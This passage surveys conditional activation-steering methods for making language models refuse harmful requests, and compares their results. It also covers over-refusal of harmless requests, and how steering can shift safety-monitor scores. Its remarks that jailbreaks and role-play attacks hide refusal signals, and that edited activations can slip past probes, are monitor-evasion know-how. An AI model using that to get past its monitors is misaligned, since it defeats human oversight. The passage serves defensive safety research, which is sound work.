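| AlphaSteer | Selected layers | The same layers |
| MARS | One selected layer | The same layer |
| TRACE | Layer 14, 20 or 34, depending on the model | The same layer |
| Activation capping | Layers 46–53 of 64, or 56–71 of 80 | The same layers |
| SafeSwitch | The last layer, after three tokens of the reply | The output step |
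| AltSteer | All layers, at the last prompt token | Layer by layer, while the model writes |

### Reading early and steering later

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, the best-known form of conditional steering, which steers a model only when a monitor's score crosses a threshold. CAST scores a prompt by how closely its activation aligns with a condition vector, a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. If the score crosses the threshold, CAST adds a refusal vector in every forward pass after the prompt.

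Lee and colleagues tested seven models with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters. The models refused an average of 44% of harmful requests without steering, 84% with CAST and 93% when Lee and colleagues steered every request. For harmless requests, the rates were 1.8%, 3.6% and 85%. Compared with steering every request, CAST therefore prevented nearly all of the false refusals but lost about a fifth of the increase in refusals of harmful requests.

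Lee and colleagues generally searched only the first half of the layers for a place to check the condition, so their choice of layers 7 and 8 isn't evidence that later layers would work worse. *PatchBench* (2026), which measures the side effects of changing activations, also steers at layers after the condition layer in its version of CAST.

The low rate of false refusals may not hold for other traffic, because the harmless prompts used for training and testing both came from Alpaca, a collection of simple instructions. *AltSteer* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) ran CAST's search on Llama-3.1-8B, where it selected layer 13, and found that the resulting trigger fired on many math problems. A trigger that separates two datasets well may be relying on differences in their style, which would make it unreliable on math problems because they resemble neither dataset.

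### Reading and steering at the same layer

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do without a threshold. They multiply the activation by a matrix Δ and add the result:

h becomes h + λΔh

They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless training prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. Suppose every harmless activation has zero as its second number, as in (3, 0) and (5, 0), while a harmful activation is (3, 2). If Δh is the second number times (0.5, 2), the intervention adds nothing to the harmless activations and adds (1, 4) to the harmful one.

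Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer made models refuse more jailbreaks than earlier steering methods did and largely preserved their general abilities. But the constraint protects only requests that resemble the harmless training examples. It could also prevent AlphaSteer from steering jailbroken requests, because their activations can lie close to those of harmless requests, as Goyal and Daumé found.

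*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) takes refusal directions derived from text and applies them to models that also accept images and video. Amplifying the refusal direction at layer 10 made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of safe image requests. Image activations pointed along the refusal direction whatever the image showed.

The MARS method first subtracts the average activation for randomly colored images, then steers only if the remainder has a positive component along the refusal direction. The length of the push equals the distance to the average accepted or average refused text prompt, whichever is closer. This length doesn't depend on how far the activation is past the boundary, so an input barely on the refusal side can get a large push.

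D'Incà and colleagues report a 59.4% gain in refusals of video jailbreaks for Qwen3-VL. MARS steers all the prompt tokens but only the first token of the reply, because that token largely determines the rest.

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks every token as the model writes. It sorts activations into 800 recurring patterns and counts a pattern as harmful if it is more common in harmful responses than in responses overall. When a token's activation matches a harmful pattern, TRACE rotates it toward a nearby benign one without changing its length. During training, the patterns must also help predict activations four layers later, but TRACE doesn't edit that later layer. Each edit affects the next token, and the first token of the reply is never steered.

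In six tests on three 8-billion-parameter models, the share of harmful answers fell from 63–87% to 6–59%. The refusal rate on prompts the models had originally answered safely changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. In the same tests, Garg and colleagues' version of CAST raised it by 9 to 34 points. Not all of the extra refusals were false alarms, since a safe original answer could itself be a refusal of a harmful request.

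Although the refusal rate stayed stable, TRACE edited 1,081 of 1,441 safe responses in Qwen3-8B, changing about 11% of their tokens. The refusal rate doesn't measure whether these edits made the answers less accurate. In three of the six tests, the chosen strength failed one of four checks on text quality, so degraded text may explain part of the drop in harmful answers.

### Activation capping

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a method that sets a minimum instead of adding a fixed vector. The axis v is the difference between a model's average activation as its normal assistant self and its average activation while playing other characters. If v has length 1 and τ is the minimum, capping computes

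h becomes h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

If τ = 5, an activation whose projection on v is 3 is pushed 2 units toward the assistant, and one whose projection is 7 doesn't change. Each layer checks and corrects its own activation at every token.

The researchers varied the position and number of capped layers in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The best settings capped layers between about 70% and 90% depth, later than most of the steering layers in earlier sections. These settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a character, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of responses harmful.

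The four tests don't cover harmless role-play, which capping could make worse. The minimum is also close to the average projection of ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably shifts many of them slightly.

Capping may affect users differently depending on their language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the ordinary assistant state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. It was above the capping minimum, which was set using English text, only in English. Capping would therefore change ordinary replies in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text online.

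The English direction carries over to other languages better than the minimum does. In nine languages, strong steering toward the assistant along the English axis reduced harmful help about as much as steering along each language's own axis. Developers may be able to keep one direction and set a separate minimum for each language.

### Waiting for the model to start its answer

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, describe SafeSwitch, which uses two small neural networks as probes. One estimates whether the request is harmful, and the other whether the model will comply:

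P(harmful answer) = P(harmful request) × P(compliance)

SafeSwitch multiplies the estimated probability that a request is harmful by the estimated probability that the model will comply. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.27, and SafeSwitch does not intervene because the model will probably refuse anyway. If the product is above 0.5, SafeSwitch adds a trained set of weights to the output step, which makes refusals with explanations more likely.

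Compliance is easier to predict after the model has written a few tokens, so Han and colleagues wait until it has written three. The keys and values already cached remain valid despite the delay, because changing the output step does not affect them at any layer. Steering at late layers often fails to change an answer's content, but a refusal can begin with a few standard words, and a change to the output step can directly make those words more likely.

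The share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered in SORRY-Bench, a test with 45 categories of harm, fell from 58% to 7% when the training data for the added weights included examples from SORRY-Bench. When Han and colleagues left those examples out, the share fell only to 30%.

AltSteer also waits for a full pass. It compares the last prompt token with the refusal direction at every layer, averages the similarities and steers if the average is above zero. Kwon and colleagues use two vectors, one for refusal and one for explanations and safer alternatives, and change their strengths over the reply:

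refusal strength = starting value × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = starting value × (1 + √(i/T))

Here i is the number of tokens written so far and T is the maximum length. With T = 400, the refusal strength falls to 75% of its starting value after 25 tokens and 50% after 100. A short reply may end before much of the shift toward alternatives has happened.

Kwon and colleagues report that AltSteer makes refusals more helpful without reducing usefulness on harmless requests. However, its trigger responds to signs that the model is already inclined to refuse, and Chua and colleagues found that some role-play attacks suppress those signs. AltSteer may therefore do more to improve refusals than to catch requests the model would have answered.

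The table shows the results before and after each intervention where the studies allow it. The tests differ, so it can't rank the methods.

| Method and model | Harmful requests | Harmless or safely answered requests | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, average of seven models | Refused: 44% → 84% | Refused: 1.8% → 3.6% | – |
| SafeSwitch, Llama-3.1-8B | Answered: 58% → 7% | Answered, alarming wording: 74% → 63% | Trivia: 68.1% → 68.1% |
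| SafeSwitch, Ministral-8B | Answered: 81% → 8% | Answered, alarming wording: 79% → 56% | Trivia: 58.4% → 58.4% |
| TRACE, Qwen3-8B, WildGuard prompts | Harmful answers: 87% → 31% | Refused: 24.8% → 25.4% | – |
| Activation capping, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B | Harmful answers cut by nearly 60% | – | No overall loss on four tests |

SafeSwitch shows why ability tests can't replace tests of false refusals. Although it left trivia scores almost unchanged, it made Ministral-8B stop answering nearly a third of the harmless but alarmingly worded requests that the model had answered before.

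### Does a probe improve steering toward "I don't know"?

Sadeghi and Becker tested conditional steering in a case where refusing would be the right response. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions and steered them toward saying they didn't know. They used a probe on the last prompt token at about 44% depth to select which questions to steer, and they steered at the same layer.

They called a wrong answer uncertain if none of six attempts was correct and the model repeated its first answer in at most two of the other five. To meet their criterion, the probe had to keep at least 80% of the increase in "I don't know" replies on these questions and lose at most half as many correct answers as steering every question did. The table gives changes in percentage points.

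| Model | Uncertain errors avoided, all steered | Uncertain errors avoided, with probe | Correct answers lost, all steered | Correct answers lost, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 29 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 17 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Only Qwen met the criterion. In Llama, the probe left too many uncertain errors unsteered. In Gemma, steering lost few correct answers even without the probe, and the probe only reduced that number from five to four, so the result depends on a single question.

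Sadeghi and Becker also tried a trigger that needs no probe. It uses the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first answer token:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The entropy trigger met the criterion in Llama, where it kept 90% of the gain with 46% of the downside, but failed in Qwen and Gemma. Neither trigger is better across all three models. The entropy is available only after the last layer, so using it to decide whether to steer the last prompt token requires processing that token again.

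Steering with the probe still worked better than steering every question more weakly. Sadeghi and Becker weakened the steering of every question until it lost only as many correct answers as steering with the probe did. The weaker steering avoided 25, 12 and 15 points of uncertain errors in the three models, compared with 29, 25 and 17 with the probe. Neither trigger addresses confident errors, which the model repeats in at least four of the other five attempts. Steering every question turned only 2% to 5% of these into "I don't know".

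### What happens to a monitor after an intervention?

Steering can change a monitor's score even if the text stays the same. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by a, to an activation changes the score of a linear probe with weights w at that layer by a(w·v). If w = (2, −1), v = (1, 0) and a = 2, the score rises by 4.

Small shifts in a monitor's scores matter when its threshold is strict. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them. If steering raises every score by one standard deviation, the false positive rate becomes about 9%. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the rate falls to 0.04%, but the monitor also misses more harmful texts.

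A monitor placed before the first altered layer avoids this problem, as with circuit breakers. For example, when CAST steers layers 17 to 24, it can affect a monitor at layer 7 only by changing the text the model generates. SafeSwitch avoids the problem in the same way for monitors at every layer, because it changes only the output step.

If the monitor has to read later layers, the developer can set one threshold for steered conversations and another for unsteered ones. A single threshold set on ordinary traffic would be wrong for exactly the conversations the first monitor flagged.

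Resetting the threshold isn't enough if steering moves harmful activations into the region that the monitor treats as harmless. TRACE is designed to move activations from harmful patterns toward benign ones, so a monitor just after the edit might not flag the text even if it is still harmful. To check TRACE's effect, Garg and colleagues ran the finished text through the model again without steering. They found more patterns of refusal and redirection, but patterns associated with simulated cyberattacks remained common. This check requires another pass over the text, so it suits audits better than live monitoring.

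Interventions can also interfere with one another. Lee and colleagues found that rules for removing some refusals and adding others can weaken each other. Activation capping is less vulnerable to this when it acts on neighboring layers. If the change made at layer 46 carries over to layer 47, the cap at layer 47 adds only what is still missing.

### Steering, blocking, escalation or human review?

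A monitor can also trigger a response that doesn't touch the activations, such as stopping the reply. TRACE's detector allows a rough comparison between stopping and steering. On Qwen3-8B and the WildGuard prompts, the detector flagged 88% of harmful responses and 4.5% of safe ones. Steering lowered the share of harmful answers from 87% to 31% and hardly changed refusals. Stopping every flagged reply would have interrupted more of the harmful ones than steering prevented, but steering let nearly all the safe ones continue.

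Stopping a response only blocks the text that comes after the flag. On one dataset, half of the harmful InternLM3-8B responses that the detector caught were more than 17% complete when it flagged them. Unless the developer holds text back, the user has already seen that part. Blocking at the prompt avoids this, but the monitor then can't use evidence from the response.

Escalating to a larger classifier, as Anthropic's and Google's cascades do, makes false alarms less harmful and works with a probe at any layer. It seems better than steering for severe misuse, where the harmful answers that steering fails to prevent would be unacceptable. Steering suits cases where the user should still get an answer, such as when the model should admit uncertainty or stay in the assistant role.

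Human review is too slow to protect a live conversation and quickly becomes expensive. In the earlier example of a service with a million harmless requests a day, spending five minutes on each false alarm would take about 42 hours of work a day at a false positive rate of 0.05%, and 833 hours at 1%.

Records of why a system intervened could help reviewers, but so far they are hard to read. TRACE logs the harmful and benign patterns behind each edit, and Garg and colleagues had a language model name them. Only 7.9% of edits had an agreed name for both kinds of pattern.
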